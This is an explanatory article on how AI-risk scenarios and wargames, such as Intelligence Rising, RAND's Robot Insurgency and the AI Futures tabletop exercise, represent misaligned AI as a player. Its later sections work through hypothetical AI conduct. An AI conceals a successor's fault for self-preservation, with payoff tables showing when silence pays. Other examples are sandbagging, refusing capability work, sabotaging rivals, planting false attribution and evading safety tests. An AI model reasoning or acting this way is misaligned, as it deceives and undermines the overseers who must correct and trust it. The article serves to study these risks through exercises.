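# How scenario exercises and wargames represent misaligned AI as a player

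## What scenarios and wargames are, and what makes an AI a player in one

Scenarios and wargames are two ways of thinking through possible future events. A scenario is a written story, with dates, of how events could unfold, and its writers choose every move. A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based game in which people take assigned roles, such as a president or the head of a company, and decide over several rounds what they would do. A tabletop exercise about conflict is usually called a wargame. Armies, businesses and emergency planners have relied on these methods for decades. Since 2017, researchers have also applied them to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including AI with goals its developers did not intend.

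Whoever designs such an exercise has to decide how to represent the AI. They can treat it as equipment that fails, script its behaviour in advance as they would a hurricane's, or have someone make its decisions during the exercise. Participants can bluff, threaten or strike a deal with an opponent, whereas they can only prepare for a hurricane and react to it.

### Written scenarios

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) traces scenario analysis back at least to the 1960s, when the strategist Herman Kahn pioneered it at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Shell made it famous in business by using it to get through the 1973 oil crisis better than its rivals. A scenario has to be plausible enough to be worth preparing for, but it does not have to come true.

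Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting from the present and asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started again many times, until they had a version they believed. They then wrote a second, more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, according to the project's website.

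A story of this kind has to give details, so a reader who disagrees can point to the month where events stop being believable. Writers can also run a rough sort of experiment by changing some assumptions and seeing how the story changes. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variant of the same organisation's *AI 2027* that changes two main assumptions: the leading company now has close competitors, and its AI resists being shut down. It keeps the same timeline, because changing too much at once would have made the two stories harder to compare. Both stories are imagined, however, so the second can differ from the first only in ways its writers thought of.

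Readers can't infer from a scenario how likely its events are. Kokotajlo and his co-authors admit that much of theirs is guesswork. One member of the team told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that with unlimited time they would have described a range of futures, but they had the resources for two. Some scenarios are recommendations rather than forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes what its writers think governments should do.

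### How a round of a game runs

In the smallest games, a facilitator gives people a prompt and questions them about their decisions for an hour or two. In the largest, military staffs spend months preparing a wargame that lasts for days. Tabletop exercises fall in between, and nearly all games about advanced AI are this size.

A round begins with a briefing. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran exercises at RAND, described in *Infinite Potential* (2025), in which 10 to 16 people played senior members of the US government. A subject expert briefed the players on an unfolding crisis involving artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that could do any intellectual task a person can) and took their questions.

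The players then move, and how they do so varies a good deal. RAND's players work towards one recommendation for the president through discussion. In Intelligence Rising, a game about rival states and companies racing to build advanced AI, each team commits to its actions without knowing what the other teams have chosen that turn, and can keep some of its actions secret even afterwards.

Next comes adjudication, which means deciding what happens as a result. It can rely on rules, dice or a facilitator's judgment, and often mixes them. The facilitator in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise is called "Reality", according to *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance. "Reality" speaks for everybody who is not at the table and rolls dice when an outcome is truly uncertain. Each turn takes about half an hour and represents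 one to three months. Large wargames may have a separate team of adjudicators, known as a white cell, partly so that players do not suspect the facilitator of bias. RAND's format has very little adjudication. The research team writes both turns beforehand, so the second briefing presents the same new stage of the crisis whatever the players recommended in the first turn.

The game ends with a debrief. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) describe how this worked in their early games in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*. The facilitator revealed whatever had stayed hidden, and players then judged how well their roles had done and recorded any disagreement with the rulings. Avin et al. regard the debrief as a check on the facilitator, whose own view of the world shapes much of what happens in a loosely structured game.

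### What a game is good for

Smith and his co-authors at RAND argue that games help when nobody yet knows how the parts of a policy problem relate to each other, or even which parts matter. They see AGI as such a problem because it does not exist and experts disagree about what would count as AGI. They also expect governments to make most of their AGI policy during crises, so they watch what experienced officials ask for under pressure, then list the open questions, missing capabilities and plans that someone should write. RAND's Girven says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction.

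Avin and his co-authors borrow a different criterion from the policy scholar Edward Parson, who held that role-play suits problems in which the key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several agents. The designer of a game about AI therefore has to decide, before the first session, whether an advanced AI would be one of those agents. If it would, a game in which nobody decides for the AI leaves out part of the interaction that justified playing a game. The omission matters little if the AI would behave more like a tool or a natural hazard.

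Some evidence suggests that acting out a conflict improves forecasts. Avin and his co-authors cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which both experts and novices forecast poorly when they only imagined themselves in another party's position. Groups that took on the roles and interacted came much closer to what the real parties had decided. The participants were playing other people, however, so it is still unknown whether the advantage holds when a person plays a kind of machine nobody has encountered.

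A handful of sessions is also too few to estimate probabilities. The same few people may design a game, run it and write up the results, as the facilitators of Intelligence Rising did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that this overlap pushes the stories in particular directions.

### Weights, copies and factions

Suppose an airline and a consumer-rights group rent the same chatbot from its developer. The developer trained the model once, which produced its weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. Thefts of weights matter so much in these scenarios because they give the thief a copy of the AI without removing the owner's.

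Each running instance is a copy. On the morning after a storm, thousands of copies answer stranded passengers at once, all from one set of weights. They behave differently because of the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a copy. The airline tells its copies to offer vouchers before cash, while the consumer group tells its own to obtain every refund the law allows. A passenger's copy may then haggle with the airline's.

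A collective is all the copies of one model, treated as a single actor. An AI faction is a group of copies that pursues one set of goals, whether or not other groups share its weights. The refund dispute involves one collective and two factions. A game designer who gives "the AI" a single seat has already decided that the collective matters more than the factions.

Neither faction is misaligned, though. Both are doing what their operators asked, presumably within the model specification (the "Spec" in *AI 2027*), which is the developer's written statement of how its AI should behave. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers intended. If training had made this model prioritize closing a conversation over telling the truth, both sides' copies would share the fault because it would be in the weights.

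Some writers define misalignment by an AI's conduct, without reference to its goals. The Washington Times (2025) quoted a RAND expert who defined a misaligned AGI as one that operates in ways inconsistent with its designers' or operators' intentions. That definition is broad enough to nearly include simple malfunctions. The same expert also warned of AI with enough autonomy to count as "an independent actor on the global stage", which is a much stronger idea. The 2026 competing-AIs scenario uses a still stronger concept, adversarial misalignment, in which the AI has settled long-term goals that conflict with its makers' goals and knows it must work against its makers to get what it wants.

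### Four tests

An AI in a scenario or game is a player if it passes four tests.

1. It has goals. Somebody can say what the AI is trying to bring about, so that some outcomes are better for it than others.
2. It has information of its own. It knows things that the other participants do not, and they can keep things from it.
3. It chooses among options. At a given moment it could do more than one thing, and nobody fixed the choice before the session.
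4. Its choices respond to others. When the humans act differently, so does the AI.

An AI can count as a player without being conscious or especially intelligent. Kokotajlo and his co-authors invite sceptical readers to replace "understands" with "behaves as if it understands", and talk of an AI's goals can be read the same way.

In practice, something can pass one test and fail another. A computer virus in a security drill can react to a repair by spreading elsewhere, but nobody can offer it anything it wants. An AI run by the facilitator has trouble with the second test, because the facilitator has read the humans' secret orders. In a written scenario, a character can have goals, secrets and choices, and can respond to what the humans do, but the author also chooses the humans' moves, so nobody in the story can surprise the person who writes the AI.

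### One blackout, told three ways

Imagine that a city's electricity company lets an AI run the grid. One night in January, the power fails in three districts, including at a hospital. The mayor's team meets at midnight, knowing only that the AI opened the breakers.

Suppose first that the cutoff is an accident. A software update gave the AI a false reading of demand, so it cut off what looked like excess load. The team calls the engineers, who reverse the update. What the mayor announces or conceals has no effect on what the AI does.

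The AI could instead be a scripted event, a development that the organisers wrote in advance. In the second turn, they read from a prepared card that the AI has locked out the operators and spread to two neighbouring grids, even if the team isolated the network in the first turn. If somebody suggests asking the AI what it wants, no one can answer for it because no one has decided its goals.

In the third version, a woman across the table plays the AI from a private sheet of instructions. Her AI's goal is to stay in service, and the company plans to replace it in February. She knows that the backup control room is out of order, but the mayor doesn't. She doesn't know whether anyone suspects the AI. She could withhold power and demand a new contract, restore it and blame a sensor, or wait. Then the mayor sends crews to work the breakers by hand. This removes most of her leverage, so she reconnects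 the hospital and offers to help look for the fault. The mayor's team may well finish the game believing that the outage was an accident.

The first hour looks the same to the mayor in all three versions. The accident tests the city's repair crews, and the script its emergency plans. Only in the third version, where the AI responds to the team's moves, can the team discover that those moves taught it to hide.

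### The main works

The AI's role in these exercises ranges from player to tool. *The Treacherous Turn is finished! (AI-takeover-themed tabletop RPG)* (Kokotajlo, 2023) announced a role-playing game in which all the players jointly act as the misaligned AI, while a game master runs the humans. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions with German, Dutch and French officials in which criminals exploit an AI model as a tool for cyberattacks.

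| Work | Authors | Date | Form | Who decides the AI's moves | AI actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Avin and colleagues | Tabletop version 2019 | Tabletop exercise | Nobody; the facilitator judges how safe an advanced AI is | None |
| The Treacherous Turn | Announced by Kokotajlo | 2023 | Tabletop role-playing game | All the players together | One |
| *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | Written scenario with two endings | The authors | Two main ones, American and Chinese |
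| AI Futures tabletop exercise | AI Futures Project | In use by 2025 | Tabletop exercise | A participant | One role, which can stand for several AIs |
| Robot Insurgency | Smith and colleagues | Played and published in 2025 | Tabletop exercise in two turns | The organisers' script | None; the script includes many rogue agents |
| 2026 competing-AIs scenario | AI Futures Project | 2026 | Written scenario | The authors | Four at the start, one per company |
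| European exercises on cyber misuse | Shamir and colleagues | July 2026 | Tabletop exercise in two turns | The organisers' script, with criminals using the AI | None |

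## Exercises in which nobody plays the AI

Intelligence Rising and RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise both deal with AI that its developers fail to control, but nobody plays the AI in either one. Intelligence Rising treats misalignment as a risk that comes with a technology. Teams build the most advanced AI in the game and then roll dice to find out whether it was safe. In Robot Insurgency, the organisers wrote the AI's attack in advance. The organisers of both exercises therefore didn't have to decide what a misaligned AI would want.

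### Teams and technologies in Intelligence Rising

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tested a first version of the game with Shahar Avin of Cambridge in July 2017. For two years the game had hardly any rules. Players took roles in governments, armies, companies, think tanks or bodies such as the United Nations, and the facilitator ruled on whatever they attempted. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams that neither developed advanced AI nor governed the companies developing it could do little and rarely changed the outcome.

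The structured game of 2019 has four teams, normally of two or three people each. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, usually Alphabet (Google's parent) and Tencent, though Microsoft and Baidu also appear. In the version that Avin and colleagues describe, each government team has a president and a defence chief, and each company team has a chief executive and the head of its AI lab.

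A game lasts four to six rounds, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the introductory slides for players. Each round takes about half an hour and represents two years. In each round a team takes two actions, at least one of them public, using its military strength ("hard power"), influence ("soft power"), hacking ability ("cyber power") or budget. For instance, China might bribe engineers at a Western company, or Alphabet might open research centres in Africa. The facilitator uses six-sided dice to decide whether such actions succeed, and a five or six is a success.

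Every team also has to assign all its "AI talent", a resource that represents researchers, data and computing power combined. Avin et al. gave teams one die for each unit of talent they put into a project. If a five or six counts as a success here too, and one success is enough, a single unit succeeds a third of the time and three units about 70 per cent of the time (1 − (2/3)³). Teams therefore tend to finish projects faster with more talent, which helps explain why players work so hard to acquire it.

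Teams do research by moving along a technology tree, a chart of which technologies must be developed before others. The online version, in use from 2020, has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and the other for reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. New technologies open up products and capabilities. After developing a general language model, for example, a team can turn it into a product that earns a point of budget or use it for automated propaganda, which adds a point of soft power. Many applications also raise "concerns", harms that the designers wrote beforehand and that players can try to limit. If nobody addresses these harms, they reduce global stability, which starts at seven out of ten and may fall to two or three by the fourth turn.

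The fourth and last level of the tree is radically transformative AI, or RTAI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. One form of RTAI is Comprehensive AI Services, researcher Eric Drexler's idea of a large collection of specialised systems that together can do nearly everything. The other is AGI, which the designers define as an agentic system that pursues goals. So the game includes an AI that has goals by definition, but no one at the table knows what they are or acts on them.

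A team can win by developing RTAI safely or by holding a three-point lead over every other team in one of the four resources for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone develops RTAI with insufficient safety measures. The AI has no way to win, and an AI takeover of the world counts as a defeat for all four teams.

### The safety roll

Players can improve the odds of a safe result by developing the safety technologies in the tree, but the talent a team assigns to them can't be used to get ahead. Gruetzemacher et al. found that companies close to RTAI either ignored safety until the end or tried to get governments and rivals to share the burden. They then hurried to develop the missing safety technologies before deployment.

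Once a team is ready to deploy, the facilitator usually asks outright whether it would rather wait. If the team goes ahead, it makes a dice roll called the RTAI safety check. The facilitator has some discretion over how safe the system is at that point, and the three facilitators did not all use it the same way. Even when every party has kept a treaty to slow down until RTAI is verifiably safe, the facilitator typically still calls for the roll, because both the treaty's institutions and the technical safety work might fail.

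Several teams often reach RTAI on the final turn. Each team rolls separately to determine whether its system is safe, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending for everyone. If each system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe and the rolls are independent, the chance of a good ending is 70 per cent with one deployment, 49 per cent with two and 34 per cent with three. A company that deploys second can therefore lower the chance of a good ending even if its system is no more dangerous than the first.

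In one online game, the United States spent several rounds negotiating an agreement to stop most research on AI capabilities, and all the teams signed. Alphabet then broke the agreement and tried to build AGI, reasoning that if someone was going to build it, the company with the most safety research should be first. China responded with cyberattacks and a strike on Alphabet's headquarters. That left Alphabet with a single unit of talent, and its roll to complete AGI failed. China gained a decisive lead in cyber power, chose Comprehensive AI Services over AGI and spent years validating its safety procedures. The facilitator rolled a ten-sided die, and the system turned out to be safe.

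Throughout, nobody questioned an AI, tested one or received an answer from one. A failed safety roll can represent deception, for example by an AI that behaved well in the laboratory because it knew its developers were watching, then changed its behaviour after deployment. But players learn of the failure only after making their last decision, so they can't fall for the deception or catch it.

### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

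Gruetzemacher et al. base their findings on almost 200 hours of play, in 43 games that three of them facilitated between September 2020 and July 2024. Most groups had 8 to 12 participants, but five games at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk, had 20 to 60. Other groups came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses. The facilitators counted at least 39 games that included experts in the field.

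The findings rest largely on the facilitators' memories. After each game they could record its main events in a form, but they did so for only 17 of the 43. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any games, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. Each then wrote separate answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how running the games had changed the facilitators' own views. Saeri then led a session in which the three sorted their answers into groups on a virtual whiteboard, with twelve groups for the question about recurring storylines.

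Most of these exercises involve racing and secrecy. When teams made all their research public, the companies almost always began to race. They poached each other's staff and urged governments to take AI safety seriously while often neglecting it themselves, a contrast that Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) highlighted. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI research and the other in cyber power, so a successful theft on the last turn could give both sides the means to deploy.

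The blocs usually followed national lines. Players for China and its company tended to sit together and plan as one team without being told to, whereas American companies more often acted without telling their government. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying RTAI. In about a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan for its chip factories, which slowed AI development but didn't stop it.

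Agreements to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly were rare, and some facilitators tested them with a "defection check". The facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply or cheat, and made cheating harder if the parties had put work into verification. At least one team with significant research capacity usually cheated.

Governments mostly reacted to the previous problem. Some players were still working on misinformation and data rules when companies were about to build RTAI. The designers intended something like this, since they built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The American team also faced an election every second turn. The facilitators found that a switch from a Democratic to a Republican president usually upset earlier agreements. But they also found that even American players were bad at switching between playing a president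 of one party and playing one of the other, so it is hard to say how much of the disruption came from politics and how much from the acting.

According to Gruetzemacher et al., no team delayed deploying RTAI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered the choice in almost every game. Many players knew the arguments for caution well, which makes the result more worrying. China's years of validation in the online game are at least a partial exception, perhaps because China had by then beaten its rivals and was under no pressure to hurry. The end of a game also distorts decisions, because a team that waits on the last turn never gets to deploy, while a real company could deploy the following year. The games often went better when players paused earlier, before anyone had reached the top of the tree, though the facilitators thought such caution less realistic.

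The facilitators' own opinions changed too. They became more worried about war between states over AI, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. This was partly because players representing China tended to take safety seriously. But most of the players were from Europe and the United States, and many felt less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones, so they may have made China either more careful or less careful than it would really be.

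Gruetzemacher et al. acknowledge such weaknesses. The three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic background, and they regularly discussed their experiences with each other, so their recollections aren't independent. Participants heard about the game by word of mouth and were mostly young, educated and well off. The game also has no teams for start-ups, although start-ups were producing some of the best AI systems. The study was peer reviewed and appeared in the journal *Futures* in 2025, but peer reviewers can't check what happened in a game three years earlier. *Intelligence Rising*, a web page by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), describes surveys before and after each game, which may provide better evidence of the effect on players.

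All twelve patterns describe companies and governments. They are some evidence of how people behave when they believe a decisive technology is within reach, because similar behaviour came up in many groups under different facilitators. But they provide no evidence about how a misaligned AI would behave, or how people would treat one that talked to them.

### Robot Insurgency

RAND's exercise starts where Intelligence Rising ends, after people have lost control. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security. The facilitator chaired the meeting as National Security Advisor. Players represented the interests of their office and did not have to imitate the person who actually held it.

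The make-up of the groups varied a great deal:

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

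Only 17 of the 50 participants had worked in government, and 11 of them took part in the fourth run. Smith et al. often report how many runs a point came up in, but they don't separate the officials' views from the analysts'. A finding from all four runs therefore includes at least one group made up entirely of officials, while a finding from only two runs may reflect little input from people with government experience.

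The first turn opens in late 2025 or early 2026 with a huge cyberattack. The committee doesn't know who has taken over self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks are coming in from around the world.

Participants found that they could hardly choose a response until they knew who was behind the attack. If China had done it, they saw an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. The United States couldn't prepare for war in the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for close cooperation, so participants looked for measures that made sense in every case, such as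 protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached. They also worried about a second attack, and became more aggressive the less they knew about that danger.

In the second turn, a week later, the committee learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking control of factories. Nobody knows the agents' motives, and the agents don't communicate.

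All four groups now wanted to strike back, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. All four also said that Washington should set up a back channel to Beijing so that the two governments could discuss the danger before any such crisis. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the chaos. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that any joint response would need. Two groups couldn't agree on whether civilians should help by smashing dangerous machines.

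Participants also wanted to understand the AI. They asked for a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack, and for the ability to capture and study versions of the model. They wanted an analysis of the AI's psychology and motives, partly so they could communicate with it. They had to guess its goals before they could recommend anything. They treated the AI as somebody with intentions, although the organisers had given it none that a player could discover.

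### What players can't do without an AI seat

When nobody plays the AI, the most obvious loss is the chance to bargain with it. In the scripted version of the blackout, for example, nobody can answer for the AI, so the committee can't find out whether a deal was available.

The AI also can't adapt its deception to what players do. This matters most in the first turn of Robot Insurgency, where the players' decisions depend on attribution. An AI watching the committee would have good reason to plant evidence against China as soon as American forces moved towards Taiwan, since a conflict would keep the two countries from cooperating against it. In RAND's version, the players learn the truth after a week and everyone accepts it. The participants were probably right to ask for faster attribution, but they never had to test the idea against an opponent trying to mislead them.

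When nobody plays the AI, it also can't divide the humans by making offers to some of them. In Intelligence Rising, the losing side often attacks the leader out of fear. Someone playing a misaligned AI inside the leading company could contact the losing side before it attacks and offer it a copy of the weights in return for protection. That player could also tell the American government about the company's secret research. As the game is designed, secrets get out only when a human team steals or reveals them. By contrast, *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk* describes a game in which one of about a dozen participants plays a rogue AI.

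The designers have good reasons for accepting these limits. Smith et al. wanted a two-hour exercise that needs no preparation, so that they could repeat it with many kinds of people. Nobody yet knows which expertise an AI crisis will require. A prepared second turn also gives every group the same problem, apart from small changes that RAND made between runs. If one group asks for a back channel to China and another doesn't, the difference is more likely to come from the participants than from how cleverly someone played the AI. RAND plans to use this consistency in later runs by giving participants a capability they lacked, such as quick attribution, or a ready-made plan to criticise.

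Casting someone as the AI is also difficult. Smith et al. admit that nobody knows what a loss of control would look like, so the player would have to supply a psychology for the AI, and participants might mistake one colleague's theory for knowledge about machines. Rolling dice for the AI or leaving it silent at least avoids giving that impression. In Intelligence Rising, RTAI usually arrives at the very end, so someone playing it would have little to do for most of the session.

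These arguments are convincing for much of what the exercises produced. Backup systems for food and finance, secure communications and a line to Beijing would help against almost any AI, whatever its goals, and against a human attacker as well. The arguments are weaker for counterattacks, because whether it is wise to isolate a data centre or set off an electromagnetic pulse depends on what the AI does next, and a fixed script can't show how it would respond.

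### The same choice in game theory

Game theorists decide whether to include AI as a player when they list the players in a model. In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race to AGI as a contest between two main actors, the United States and China. He begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. In his version, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

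Some invented numbers show how this works. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is China's.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| US cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 from sabotage and only 3 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 from sabotage and 0 from cooperation. Sabotage is better in both cases, and the same holds for China, so both countries sabotage and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have had if both had cooperated.

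Root then extends his models with the powerful new weapons an AGI breakthrough might bring, with repeated play, and with the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. All three additions make the rivalry worse, even repeated play, which often helps people cooperate because they can punish a cheat later. His last extension adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate, including misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI. Unlike the earlier additions, these risks could give the two countries a reason to cooperate on non-proliferation.

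Misalignment is therefore part of the payoffs in Root's model, and the AI is not an actor. In the invented example, suppose that each country that chooses sabotage causes an expected loss of *r* for each country, because a hostile race leaves less time for safety work. If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 − *r* from sabotage and 3 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 − 2*r* from sabotage and −*r* from cooperation. In both cases cooperation is better when *r* is greater than 1, so a large enough shared danger removes the dilemma and both countries want to cooperate.

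That conclusion depends on the AI having no moves of its own. If *r* is 2, a country gets 2 for sabotaging a cooperating rival and 3 for cooperating with it. Now suppose a misaligned AI joins as a third player and fares better when the two governments are at odds. It secretly offers the United States help worth 1.5 in return for sabotaging China. Sabotage is now worth 3.5 to the United States, while cooperation is still worth 3. If the United States believes the offer, it has a reason to accept, even though the danger from AI is as great as before.

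## Exercises in which a person plays the AI

An AI can make a secret offer only if someone plays it, as a participant does in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise. That person receives goals at the start, gains abilities during the game and decides what the AI does each round, while the other players try to work out whether they can trust the AI.

### How the AI Futures exercise runs

The game opens in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, an American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that outdoes the best human programmers. China has stolen the weights and is running its own version. The organisers start there because they have little confidence in their predictions for any later date. They include the theft and the race in the starting position because they think governments are unlikely to intervene in a big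 way before an AI can do a research engineer's job, and they doubt that any company will soon be secure enough to keep China out.

A session takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. The project has run more than 30 sessions. Players have included congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The roles vary from game to game. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who played the AI in 2025, sat opposite the players for the American president and the president's chief of staff. A man on his left represented everybody who works on AI safety. In *AI #92: Behind the Curve*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) describes a game from late 2024 in which he played Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the player for NATO and America's allies kept joking about how irrelevant those countries had made themselves. Parzival's *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop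 Exercise)* advertised a local version in Munich with roles such as Xi Jinping, *The New York Times*, a model called "o5" and a "decentralized AI agent ecosystem".

Organisers can also drop the AI role. *AGI × Animals Wargame* (Sentient Futures, 2025) adapted the exercise for 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement, who played governments, AI companies, farming businesses, campaigners and funders. AGI arrived as an announcement after the second of four rounds, so players could not ask it for its views on animals. It mainly affected the humans' bargaining power. Vegan employees of an AI company had briefly won a strike over the use of its technology in farming, but the company could replace them once AGI existed.

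In Adler's game, a facilitator from the *AI 2027* team guided the players, who pursued their characters' goals as they saw fit. Adler's character became more capable each round, including at training more powerful AIs, at the pace of the written scenario. In that scenario, AI progresses from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task, in about a year. The AI character therefore starts as a brilliant programmer and, in most sessions, is superintelligent by the end of the afternoon.

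Dice also settle some conflicts between human characters. In the 2024 game, Altman lost a struggle for control of a merged American AI project on a single roll, and Mowshowitz had to continue as Elon Musk. The players' own choices decided other events. The OpenAI side tried to warn the president about the AI's alignment, but the woman playing Donald Trump was busy with geopolitics and never answered.

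### Setting the AI's goals

*AI 2027* had to commit to one goal for its AI. In the podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, one of its writers, told Daniel Filan (2026) that he vaguely remembered giving their choice a probability of 10 or 20 per cent. An AI's exact goals are so hard to predict that any specific guess will probably be wrong.

Organisers who run a game many times can try different guesses about the AI's goal. If they gave that same goal a 10 to 20 per cent chance in each of 30 sessions, it would come up about three to six times, and the other sessions would explore other goals.

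Adler's first instruction was to roll dice for his character's values. He got an AI that would do right by humanity unless that endangered its own existence, in which case it would save itself. This is a more interesting part than a machine that hates people, because the humans can get a lot of honest help from such an AI as long as they don't threaten its existence.

In a 2026 version, the AI's player drew its goals from a wider distribution, which contained aligned goals, misaligned goals and combinations of the two. One possible goal was to follow the model specification, for which the players used OpenAI's published one. They took it to mean that the AI should put principles such as human rights first and obey its system prompt second. When a power struggle broke out inside an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write that prompt. An AI that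 follows its specification may therefore end up working for whoever wins such a struggle, at least until the winner asks for something the specification forbids.

The safety roll in Intelligence Rising comes at the end, but the AI Futures exercise begins with a roll for the AI's goals. The AI's player knows the result and can spend the whole game hiding it, so the players in human roles have time to be fooled or to become suspicious.

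To see how much the draw matters, imagine that a company asks its AI to check a more capable successor before release. The AI finds that the successor has picked up goals nobody intended. It can report the fault or keep quiet. If it reports, the company will stop work for months and inspect both systems, and it may well decide to scrap them. The same person, with the same information, should play this quite differently depending on the goal they drew:

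| Goal drawn | What the player should do |
|---|---|
| People's welfare | Report the fault, even if the company then scraps both systems |
| Its own preservation first, people's welfare second | Keep quiet, unless the company can make reporting safe |
| Following the specification | Report the fault if the specification requires honesty with the developer |
| Power, within ethical limits | Report the fault and use the trust this earns to ask for control of future testing |

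Suppose the AI cares about both its own survival and people's welfare. It has a 60 per cent chance of surviving if it reports a fault and 90 per cent if it keeps quiet, and things turn out well for people 90 per cent of the time after a report but only 50 per cent otherwise. Let *w* be the weight the AI puts on its own survival and 1 − *w* the weight on people's welfare. Reporting is then worth 0.6*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*), and silence is worth 0.9*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*), so reporting is better as long as *w* is below 4/7, or about 0.57. An AI that cares equally about itself and people reports the fault, while one with a weight of 0.6 on itself hides it, although the two would behave the same way in most other situations.

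The humans can change some of these decisions. If the company credibly promises to keep the old system running, and this raises the AI's chance of surviving after it reports the fault from 60 to 95 per cent, even Adler's character should report it. The promise wouldn't change what the power-seeking AI wants, and that AI was going to report the fault anyway.

For the same reason, good behaviour is weaker evidence of the AI's goals than the humans might hope. If the four goals in the table are equally likely and only the self-preserving AI keeps quiet, a report raises the probability that the AI cares about people's welfare from a quarter to a third, but it raises the probability that the AI wants power by the same amount. In one of the 2026 sessions, the AI sought power within ethical limits, and the American companies' safety tests missed it because they mainly checked for flagrant misconduct,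 which this AI wouldn't have committed.

Bad behaviour can also mislead people. Players recall a session in which the Western AI was aligned but nobody else knew it. Whenever the Western governments tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). The other players were horrified and thought it was misaligned. After the game, the AI's player explained that they had been aiming for a smooth transition. In another session, the American AI refused to work on new capabilities until people it trusted were in charge, but it was willing to sabotage China's progress. In a session where all the AIs were misaligned, they refused to build much smarter successors because they doubted they could control them. An AI that refuses to make AI more powerful could therefore have almost any goal.

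The alignment roll can affect a session's outcome more than everything the players do. Mowshowitz attributes his game's good ending to this roll. It gave the AIs goals close to what humanity would want if it knew more and reasoned better, which he thinks is much less likely in reality than misalignment. He believes the same game would have ended badly with misaligned AIs. The players agreed on a pause near the end, but it was too loose to work, and he presumes misaligned AIs would have prevented a stricter one. He gives the players some credit, since they could still have ruined the game despite the lucky roll.

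Someone has to list the possible goals and decide how likely each one is, so a distribution still reflects the organisers' opinion about how AI will turn out. One player, whose session began with a mix of following the specification and short-sighted reward hacking (gaming the measure that the AI is trained on), later called that mix optimistic and the game unrealistic. But a distribution lets the organisers express doubt, which a single scripted goal doesn't, and a group that disagrees can argue about the odds before play starts.

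### When several people share the AI

In The Treacherous Turn, the role-playing game that Kokotajlo announced, the players share one character, the AI. An earlier sketch of the idea, *Two AI risk related game design ideas*, left open whether the players would be one AI or a society of AIs.

The players keep a single record of the AI in a web tool. It stores the AI's details and upgrades, the players' notes on the world, their schemes and any long computations under way, and it updates for everyone. The players therefore share one body of knowledge and one set of abilities. They may disagree about tactics, but the game doesn't give them rival goals.

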